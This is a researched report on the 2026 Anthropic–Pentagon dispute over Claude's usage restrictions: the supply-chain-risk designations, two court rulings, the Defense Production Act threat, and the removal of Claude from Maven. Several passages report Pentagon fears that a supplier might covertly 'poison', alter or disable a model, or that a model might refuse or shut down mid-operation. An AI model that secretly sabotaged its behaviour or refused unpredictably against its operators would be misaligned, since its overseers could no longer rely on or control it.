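On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael described the restrictions more broadly on CNBC, saying that Anthropic's terms also barred "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that because many of the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, a model they cannot use for their work is a supply chain risk. In March he had similarly claimed that the terms prohibited using Claude to plan missile or bomb attacks.

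Anthropic says that by the end of the talks it was insisting on only two narrow exceptions, and Amodei listed operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude. The court record is closer to Anthropic's account. Judge Lin found that the company agreed during the talks to remove most restrictions but refused to drop two. But the order does not list the restrictions Anthropic gave up, so the 25 pages Michael read in 2025 may have barred both activities he named on CNBC.

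In a memo on 2 March, Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned a use of Claude in "warfighting systems" that the existing terms "clearly permitted". This is harder to reconcile with his broader claims. If he meant the Maduro raid, the terms already allowed Claude some role in combat operations, though perhaps not in planning strikes.

Anthropic's general rules had also changed before the CNBC interview. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reported that rules Anthropic announced on 8 October bar customers from using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software. The rules took effect on 12 November, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). Michael's description roughly fits these rules, which could restrict a weapons manufacturer that buys Claude commercially. But they came seven months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic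 a supply-chain risk, so they cannot have been a reason for the designation. Anthropic can also write different terms for a government customer.

### From ultimatum to designation

The dispute became public in January and February. Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said he would not use models "that won’t allow you to fight wars". By 17 February the disagreement was holding up an extension of Anthropic's contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Pentagon Talks Snag on AI Surveillance, Weapons* (2026). DefenseScoop linked the disagreement to the delay in bringing Claude to the Pentagon's new platform.

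Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not call its models unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

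The Pentagon then sent new contract language. Amodei said on 26 February that the new language had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses (Fortune, 2026). He refused the demand and repeated his offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

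The formal steps came afterwards. Michael finished his memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. The letter cited section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, which Congress wrote to protect national security systems from sabotage by "an adversary". The legal effect was much narrower than his post described. The designation excluded Anthropic from supplying those systems, directly or as a subcontractor, but did not stop defence contractors from using Claude for unrelated work such as payroll.

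Judge Lin struck down the section 3252 designation in August. In September, a federal appeals court upheld a second Pentagon designation (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

In the memo, Michael wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an unacceptable threat. He attributed this to Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law, its alleged demand to approve operations, its dealings with the press and its questions about an operation. He also warned that the company could disable or alter its model, but he did not say that anyone had found a flaw in the software. The memo does not discuss less drastic measures, such as letting the contract expire.

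Even so, the negotiations continued. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei later described several days of productive talks, while Michael posted that no negotiation was active. Both accounts could be true if the talks had collapsed before Michael's post. His email is good evidence that he still wanted Claude if Anthropic would accept suitable terms.

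### The Defense Production Act threat

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Title I lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Other parts of the Act let the government finance production and collect information from industry. In 2023, the Biden administration used the information power to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their work.

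The threat against Anthropic was unusual because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted to remove the conditions on its use. An order might have required Anthropic to supply the existing model without its two restrictions. Title I of the Defense Production Act clearly covers the acceptance and priority of orders, but it does not expressly let the government dictate every term of sale. Commerce Department regulations under the Act allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", provided that the supplier does not discriminate among customers. It is not obvious whether this exception would have covered Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic could have argued that the policy was a regular term of sale. The government could have answered that the rule concerns matters such as price and payment, and that Anthropic already gave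 different customers different policies.

An order to train a model that refused less would have gone further, since it would have required Anthropic to make something new. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply. Fortune (2026) noted that forcing a company to make a product comes closer to nationalising it than forcing it to provide information does. Such an order would also have been hard to enforce, because officials cannot easily tell whether reluctant researchers have trained the best model they could. The Pentagon also suspected that Anthropic might "poison" a model, and the order would have forced the company to train one for the Pentagon.

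Amodei argued that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated its maker as a danger. Judge Lin reached a similar conclusion in her order. In everyday terms, though, a supplier can be both. The only manufacturer of a vital aircraft part is a danger if it might stop deliveries, and the danger is greater because the air force has no alternative. Michael's alarm about depending on Anthropic is a concern of this kind. The Defense Production Act would be a logical response, since the government could use it to keep the parts or models coming.

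Section 3252 concerns a different danger, that an adversary might sabotage a system. Excluding the supplier makes sense if the Pentagon fears sabotage, but if it fears losing access to a vital product, exclusion causes that loss, in this case within six months. The threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it to build models conflict if both rest on a fear of sabotage, because an official who believed that Anthropic would corrupt its models should not want to force it to build more of them.

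The best defence of the Pentagon is that it offered the measures as alternatives. A military may have to rely on a supplier it distrusts until it finds another, which is consistent with the six-month phase-out. But this does not explain why Michael tried to agree a new contract on 4 March, which would have continued the relationship.

The threats also depended on what each side would lose if the relationship ended. The Pentagon had reason to consider compulsion because losing Claude would hurt its own work. Designation put pressure on Anthropic because the company could lose business from contractors as well as the Pentagon. Anthropic accepted that risk. According to Freedom Bunker, its share prospectus says that holding to its limits has cost it revenue.

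## The two court cases over the designation

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026 because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and designations under each are challenged in different courts. In August, a federal district court in San Francisco struck down the designation under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713 of Title 41. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for the Pentagon. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in their other work.

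### The two statutes

In 2010 Congress passed what became section 3252, out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. National security systems include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

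Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers information technology more generally, and under its definition the risk can come from any person, not only an adversary, who might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
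| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that the agency buys |
| Required procedure | Consultation with procurement officials, a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | A joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs, notice to the supplier with 30 days to respond, a similar written finding, and notice to Congress. In urgent cases the agency can act first and hear the supplier afterwards |
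| What the agency may do | Exclude the supplier from contracts and subcontracts for those systems | Exclude the supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts for the technology covered |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

A supplier that receives notice of an exclusion under section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic filed its petition five days after receiving its notice. It challenged the government's other measures in court in San Francisco, including Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company. Neither of those two measures was based on section 4713.

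### The March injunction

On 26 March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds while a case continues. It blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's contractor ban and the section 3252 designation, and restored the situation before the two men's posts of 27 February. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop the Pentagon from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, then restored Anthropic to its AI platform and its list of approved contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service.

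The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. That choice weakened its position in August, when it asked Judge Lin to delay her final injunction by seven days. She refused because the government had complied with the first injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

### Free speech

Both sides asked Judge Lin for summary judgment, which a court can grant without a trial when there is no genuine dispute about the important facts. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, though one of the four succeeded against only some of the agencies.

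The first claim was retaliation in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions.

The government argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation are not protected speech. Judge Lin disagreed, relying on *Janus* (2018), a Supreme Court case about union fees that held that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern. Anthropic was arguing in public about how far a government should use AI for surveillance and weapons, which went well beyond the terms of one contract. The government did not dispute that its actions would deter others. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI said that the measures discouraged professional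 debate about risks.

To assess motive, Judge Lin looked at the timing and wording of the government's actions. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei published his refusal. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael, in his memo, held the company's dealings with the press against it.

The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had stayed silent. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the measures came only after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. This is a serious argument, because the refusal and the public statements came so close together that either could have led to the measures.

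Judge Lin gave two answers. First, the government had told her it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so by its own account signing the contract would not have removed the risk. Yet Hegseth's ultimatum had allowed Anthropic to avoid the designation by signing. The government could attribute the designation to Anthropic's refusal or to a deeper distrust, but the two explanations were hard to reconcile. Second, nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern in two years under the same restrictions until the dispute became public.

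Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a buyer. Under a test named after *Pickering* (1968), they weigh its interest in running its operations against the other party's right to speak. Judge Lin held that the test did not apply, because an ordinary buyer cannot forbid other companies to trade with a supplier. She added that the government would lose even if it did, because a ban covering agencies with no national security role went far beyond addressing any risk of a sabotaged military model. At the hearing she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

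The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, criticised the judgment. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer agreed that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he said the judgment gives too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a company whose product is embedded in military systems, and that such a company should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The judgment partly answers this objection, since it leaves the Pentagon free to buy from another company. That freedom is less useful to an official who needs the embedded product now and has no equal replacement.

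### Due process

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest. Reputation alone is not such an interest. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a party whose reputation is damaged must also lose some legal right or status.

Judge Lin drew on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. In that case, the Pentagon had listed Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company", which made it ineligible for some government contracts. The appeals court held that the label and the ineligibility together entitled Hesai to due process. Judge Lin found Anthropic's position similar, since the government had called it a danger to national security and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing between April and June. She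 gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

She then considered whether advance notice would have made a difference. The Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a mistake about Anthropic's access to installed models, which the company could have corrected in a letter. The government showed no urgency that would have ruled out notice, because the Pentagon controls when it installs a new model. Secrecy did not rule it out either, since the government later filed its entire record in public.

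Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon can often use section 3252 without warning, for example against a foreign supplier with no due process rights or in a real emergency. Her ruling protects a domestic company with substantial federal business when the government cannot show why it had to act immediately.

### Administrative law

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's action if the agency exceeded its legal powers, skipped a required procedure or did not give a reasoned explanation.

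The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic. It asked the court to treat his post announcing the ban as having no legal effect. Judge Lin refused because Hegseth, a cabinet secretary, had issued the order "effective immediately" and had never withdrawn it. The Pentagon could also have enforced the ban quietly by declining to renew contracts with companies that ignored it. Several law firms had advised clients to reconsider their ties with Anthropic.

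Judge Lin read the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252 as dealing with covert acts, such as hiding malicious code. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the government did not explain why the company's hard bargaining made later sabotage likely. She warned that if a loss of trust were enough to justify a designation, the Secretary could designate any supplier he found difficult.

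The Pentagon replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not protect it from Anthropic as a subcontractor, because it would have no direct contract to cancel. This is a practical concern, since much of the military's access to Claude came through other companies' software. Judge Lin noted that Michael's memo had not raised this concern and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has suspended or debarred. Suspension and debarment require their own formal process, so they would have been slower than the designation.

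Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were not available, but nothing in the record shows that anyone considered them. He notified Congress in six identical letters that left out the discussion of alternatives the statute requires. Pentagon regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the job, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

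Judge Lin concluded that the government's stated reasons for the designation were a pretext. She noted that Michael had completed his assessment one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result, and that the government had changed its account of the danger during the case. She also cited Michael's continued attempts to reach a deal and the government's talks with Anthropic about Mythos, the company's new cyber model.

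The fourth successful claim concerned the other agencies. Section 558 of the Act forbids agencies to impose sanctions or issue orders that the law does not authorise. The government described the removal of Claude as "internal IT housekeeping". Judge Lin found violations by nine bodies:

- the Pentagon
- the Treasury
- the State Department
- the Department of Homeland Security
- the Department of Energy
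- the GSA
- the Office of Personnel Management
- the Nuclear Regulatory Commission
- the Federal Housing Finance Agency

Anthropic lost this claim against five others, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, because the record did not show that their steps were final decisions. The loss had little practical effect, since Anthropic won its free speech and due process claims against the same five.

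### The claim Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued that Trump had no power, under any statute or the Constitution, to order every agency to stop using its products. The leading case is *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

Judge Lin rejected the claim because Anthropic had not supported it well enough. The company mentioned four purchasing statutes in passing but did not sue for a violation of any of them. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a complaint that a president has exceeded his authority under a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Anthropic therefore had to show that Trump had clearly exceeded his background constitutional powers, and it did not.

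She blocked this order because it was retaliatory and came without due process. She did not decide whether a president may tell all agencies to drop a supplier. A supplier would need different grounds to challenge a later order that gave neutral reasons and followed a fair procedure.

The government asked the judge to leave the designation in place and send it back to the Pentagon for correction, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai's. She declined, because Hesai's case involved only procedural errors, while Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. She cancelled the section 3252 designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. Agencies may still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic.

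### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington case went against Anthropic from the start. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the company's petition. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted Claude for up to six more months while forbidding contractors to use it. The order left Judge Lin's injunction in place because she had not ruled on section 4713.

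Former military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, while AFPI filed the only one supporting the government. At the hearing on 19 May, however, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao as calling the model "a fundamental black box" and Katsas as worrying that it was "still unpredictable". The court then ordered two further rounds of written argument. The second followed another petition, which Anthropic apparently filed because the Pentagon had reconsidered its decision and kept the designation.

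On 25 September the court ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it; both were Trump nominees. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a nominee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented.

The majority began with Anthropic's acknowledgment that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from performing certain tasks. According to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report on myMotherLode, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block functions the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. He had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but held that a supply-chain risk under section 4713 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

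The majority also deferred to the Pentagon's judgment of the danger. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Since Anthropic cannot shut down an installed model, this is probably the Pentagon's earlier worry about refusals in combat.

The two courts described Anthropic's restrictions differently. Judge Lin looked at the usage policy, which is only a contractual promise, while the other court's majority looked at restrictions built into the model. Anthropic uses both. So the Pentagon's fear is that Anthropic might turn its two contractual limits into trained refusals in a later model.

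Henderson read the statute more narrowly. Constantin's (2026) *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* reports that she took the law to cover suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it, and said that the law's history concerns hostile states. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a repost of an ABC News story, quotes her as writing that the law does not reach "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

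The judges disagree mainly over the word "manipulate". On its own, the word can describe any deliberate change to how a product works, including training a model to refuse. Henderson reads it as closer in meaning to the words around it, such as "sabotage". The majority can answer that Congress used the word "adversary" in section 3252 but left it out of the later section 4713, which suggests that it wanted the newer law to reach further. But the majority's reading could cover every frontier lab, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic differed from the others in having an unresolved contract dispute, which the majority counted as another reason to consider Claude unreliable. A lab that accepts an "all lawful purposes" clause therefore runs less risk of designation than one that argues over it, which gives the Pentagon more leverage in later negotiations.

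### How both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case. The rulings are easy to reconcile on the definitions, because Judge Lin held that Anthropic was not an adversary likely to commit sabotage, and section 4713 does not require one. The D.C. Circuit also did not have to defend Trump's order or the contractor ban, because neither was before it.

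The free speech rulings are harder to reconcile. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon acted in retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit rejected that accusation, even though Hegseth made both designations on 3 March during the same dispute. The courts may have disagreed because they judged measures of different breadth. Judge Lin considered a government-wide ban and a boycott that no security concern could justify, so punishment was the natural explanation. The section 4713 designation was narrower, and a court that saw good security reasons for it could conclude that the Pentagon would have made it even without a motive to retaliate. Neither court can overrule the other, and only the Supreme Court could settle the disagreement for both.

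### Who may use Claude, and for what

| User | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon | It may remove Claude from its systems and refuse to buy it. |
| Contractors working for the Pentagon | They may not use Anthropic's products in that work. |
| The same contractors in other work | They may use Claude. |
| Civilian agencies | They may use Claude but do not have to. |
| Companies without Pentagon business | The designation does not apply to them. |

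The Pentagon could withdraw the designation if it wanted Claude back. Nothing in either ruling requires it to exclude Anthropic.

The line between a contractor's Pentagon work and its other work is not always clear. A company might use Claude to write software for commercial customers and later sell the same software to the military. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members had "no clear guidance" on products that already included work done with Anthropic's help. Her judgment removed the threat to contractors' unrelated business but did not resolve this uncertainty. A cautious company may stop using Claude altogether, so Anthropic could lose business that the designation does not legally cover.

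The Pentagon gained another protection in June, when a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that military personnel depend on unless the government approved first, according to Constantin. The memo directly addresses the fear that a supplier will interfere with its model, without excluding any supplier. This is some evidence that a less drastic measure than the designation was available, although the memo would not stop a lab from refusing to supply its next model.

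### The pending appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had let the Pentagon designate the company without any prior process and had overlooked what the company calls straightforward evidence of retaliation. The *Hesai* ruling may help with the first point, because the same court required advance notice in that case five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic. The Pentagon can reply that section 4713 has its own procedure for urgent cases and that it reconsidered the designation afterwards.

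The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing on 16 November. Appeals courts grant few such requests. If this one is denied, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The designation stays in force in the meantime because the D.C. Circuit never suspended it.

The government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit concerns only the March injunction. Both sides had asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. A final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction, so that appeal may no longer have any purpose. To restore the section 3252 designation, the government would have to appeal the August judgment. It ordinarily had 60 days to do so, until 26 October. The Congressional Research Service mentioned no such appeal in its paper of 14 October. The government has less reason to pursue one now, because section 4713 already lets the Pentagon exclude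 Claude. A successful appeal would matter most for Trump's order to the civilian agencies, which section 4713 cannot replace.

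## Removing Claude from military systems

The Pentagon started removing Claude while Anthropic's lawsuits were still under way, and in early October 2026 it announced that it had stopped using the company's products. Most estimates of how hard it would be for a government to leave a frontier lab are forecasts, often by people who benefit from making it look hard or easy. Because the Pentagon actually left, the memos, deadlines and officials' remarks from those months are the best available evidence of the difficulty, although they don't include a dollar cost.

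### What Claude did inside Maven

Claude's most important military use was in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at ‘Grok for Government’* describes Maven as a targeting system that searches satellite and drone imagery, location data, and other information to find targets for artillery and other weapons. In March 2026, while Maven still used Claude, the Pentagon decided to make the system a "program of record", a status that makes it easier for the whole military to adopt, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026).

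The Pentagon has not released the design, but press accounts and the usual way of building such software suggest that it worked roughly like this:

1. Maven gathers images, location data and reports from many sources.
2. A copy of Claude runs inside Palantir's platform, on Amazon servers set aside for government, as Asianet Newsable's *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Says US Military’s Claude AI Phase-Out* explains. Users reach the model through Palantir's software.
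3. An analyst types a question, or a prepared workflow sends one automatically along with the relevant data.
4. Claude returns a summary or an analysis, and a person decides what to do with it.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and appeared only in certain places. She compared it to a chatbot rather than an agent that carries out tasks on its own. It had no connection to "effectors", the systems that act in the real world, so it could not fire a weapon.

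Claude could still influence who or what the military attacked. If an officer relies on a summary of the intelligence about a building, an error in the summary can put the wrong building on a target list.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says that AI greatly speeds up the planning of strikes but does not pick targets. He claims that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming a 40-hour week, that would be a thousandfold reduction in labour. Sankar's company sells Maven. He was also speaking about AI in general, after Claude had been removed, so we cannot tell from his figures how much of the reduction was due to Claude.

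### Reported use in the Iran war

The United States began bombing Iran within hours of Trump's order of 27 February. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate combat, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran*. Using Claude did not breach the order, because the six-month phase-out had just begun.

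On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, discussed replacing the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). It is therefore well established that the military used Claude in the war, but the account of what Claude did there depends on unnamed sources.

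In September, Bloomberg reported that a US attack on a school in Minab, Iran, had killed at least 123 children, and that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Sankar disputed this account. He thought human error was likely and deferred to the final report, whose date he did not know. Amodei had said in June that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike, which is consistent with the fact that Anthropic cannot access installed models.

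The Iranian government has since accused the United States of using Maven and Claude in military operations, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026). The accusation adds little to the evidence, because Iran is a party to the war and American news outlets had been reporting the same thing for months.

### Deadlines and departure

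The original six-month period would have ended on 27 August. Breaking Defense obtained later memos that moved the date (*Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026).

| Instruction | Issued | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by Trump and Hegseth | 27 February | 27 August |
| First memo from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer | 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies' second memo | 2 April | 29 September |
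| Notice from the Air Force Research Laboratory to its contractors | 9 July | 1 September |

Davies allowed 180 days in each memo, so most of the delay came from starting the 180 days again. The two memos were almost identical, but the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin had blocked one of the two designations a week earlier, and Davies was probably reissuing the order in a form that the injunction did not affect. If so, the extra month resulted from the litigation and is not evidence that Claude was hard to replace.

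On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified systems had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

In early October a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). Sankar said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. Sources told the BBC that Claude was still in Maven the week before the Pentagon's announcement, which contradicts Michael's timing.

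Both accounts could be true if Claude remained installed in Maven after most users had switched, or if a few old workflows still depended on it. Otherwise one of them is wrong. Michael was in a good position to know, but he had reason to present the exit as quick and easy. The BBC's sources are anonymous, and they may have known about only part of a large system.

Michael used narrower wording on 20 November. When CNBC asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities", as quoted by Freedom Bunker. He added that the Pentagon did not use it for supply chain activities or for "those things that they refuse to do". If the October statement was complete, he could have just said no. He may have been speaking loosely or allowing for other uses, such as cyber defence, since the government was handling Anthropic's Mythos model separately from the contract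 dispute. The evidence is therefore stronger that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude in military operations than that it has stopped using Claude entirely.

### The work of replacing it

The Pentagon had few alternatives ready when the phase-out began. Axios reported that in mid-February Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems. xAI became the second lab approved for classified use in the same week as Trump's order, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quotes a senior administration official conceding that competing models "are just behind" in specialised government applications.

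Stanley said in March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the products used in Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service, by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies for its classified systems. The Pentagon therefore spent some of the phase-out bringing in rivals, which it would have had to do eventually if it wanted more than one supplier.

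A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models". Michael described a harder job in The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*: "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop." Both can be right. Engineers can quickly copy a new model onto a server, but they must also disconnect Claude from each piece of software that uses it and connect the replacement.

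**Security approval.** Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes months. If so, a wait of several months for a new model would be normal there and would not show that Claude was unusually hard to replace.

**Rewriting workflows.** A prompt that works well with Claude may work badly with Grok, so someone has to test each one and rewrite those that fail. The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says* cites a Reuters report that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows "built using Anthropic’s Claude code". This could mean that the workflows sent requests to Claude, in which case each needed a new model, or that programmers had used Claude to write them, in which case the finished software might run without it.

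**Retraining staff.** People who use a model for months learn where it tends to go wrong. Kahn worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, in the early stages of a change. Staff may keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the different ones its replacement makes. Heavy users with the most customised workflows are the most exposed. This risk would not appear in any budget, but in a targeting system it could be the most serious consequence of replacing Claude.

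### Contractors

In its July notice, the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it by 1 August and remove it a month later.

Finding every use is difficult because software companies build on one another's products, and a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Claude. Microsoft, for example, had its lawyers study the designation and decided it could keep offering Claude through its office and programming software to customers other than the Pentagon. A contractor that used those products for both military and civilian work would have to determine which employees could use which features.

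Alexander Harstrick, managing partner of the investment firm J2 Ventures, said that ten of its portfolio companies with Pentagon work had already stopped using Claude for defence purposes and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. He did not say what this cost them. Young companies can probably change tools more easily than a large manufacturer with thousands of programs and subcontractors.

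Contractors bore the immediate cost, but the government may end up paying some of it. The Air Force laboratory said its early deadline would leave time for "any necessary modifications to your contract", and a contractor could ask for more money or time as part of such a modification.

### Users' views of the substitutes

Michael said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He was reporting other people's opinions in support of his own policy. The users may also have been comparing the latest ChatGPT with an old version of Claude, because the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions while it was removing the model.

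The evidence of opposition to the removal is no stronger. Circlo, which summarises other outlets' news, quotes an unnamed contractor who called Claude "the best" and said the Pentagon's career IT staff "hate this move" because they had finally made military users comfortable with AI. This is one anonymous opinion, reported second-hand, so it doesn't show what most users thought.

An official also complained to Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the unclassified GenAI.mil platform, where users could not build agents, connect a model to their inbox or let other programs call it. A better model would not have fixed these problems with the Pentagon's own software. Another official was much happier with GenAI.mil and refused to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once.

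A fair test would give the same military tasks to Claude and its replacements, using versions released around the same time, and compare errors and time taken. The Pentagon may already have such results from its own tests of each model.

### Dependence, delay or wartime caution

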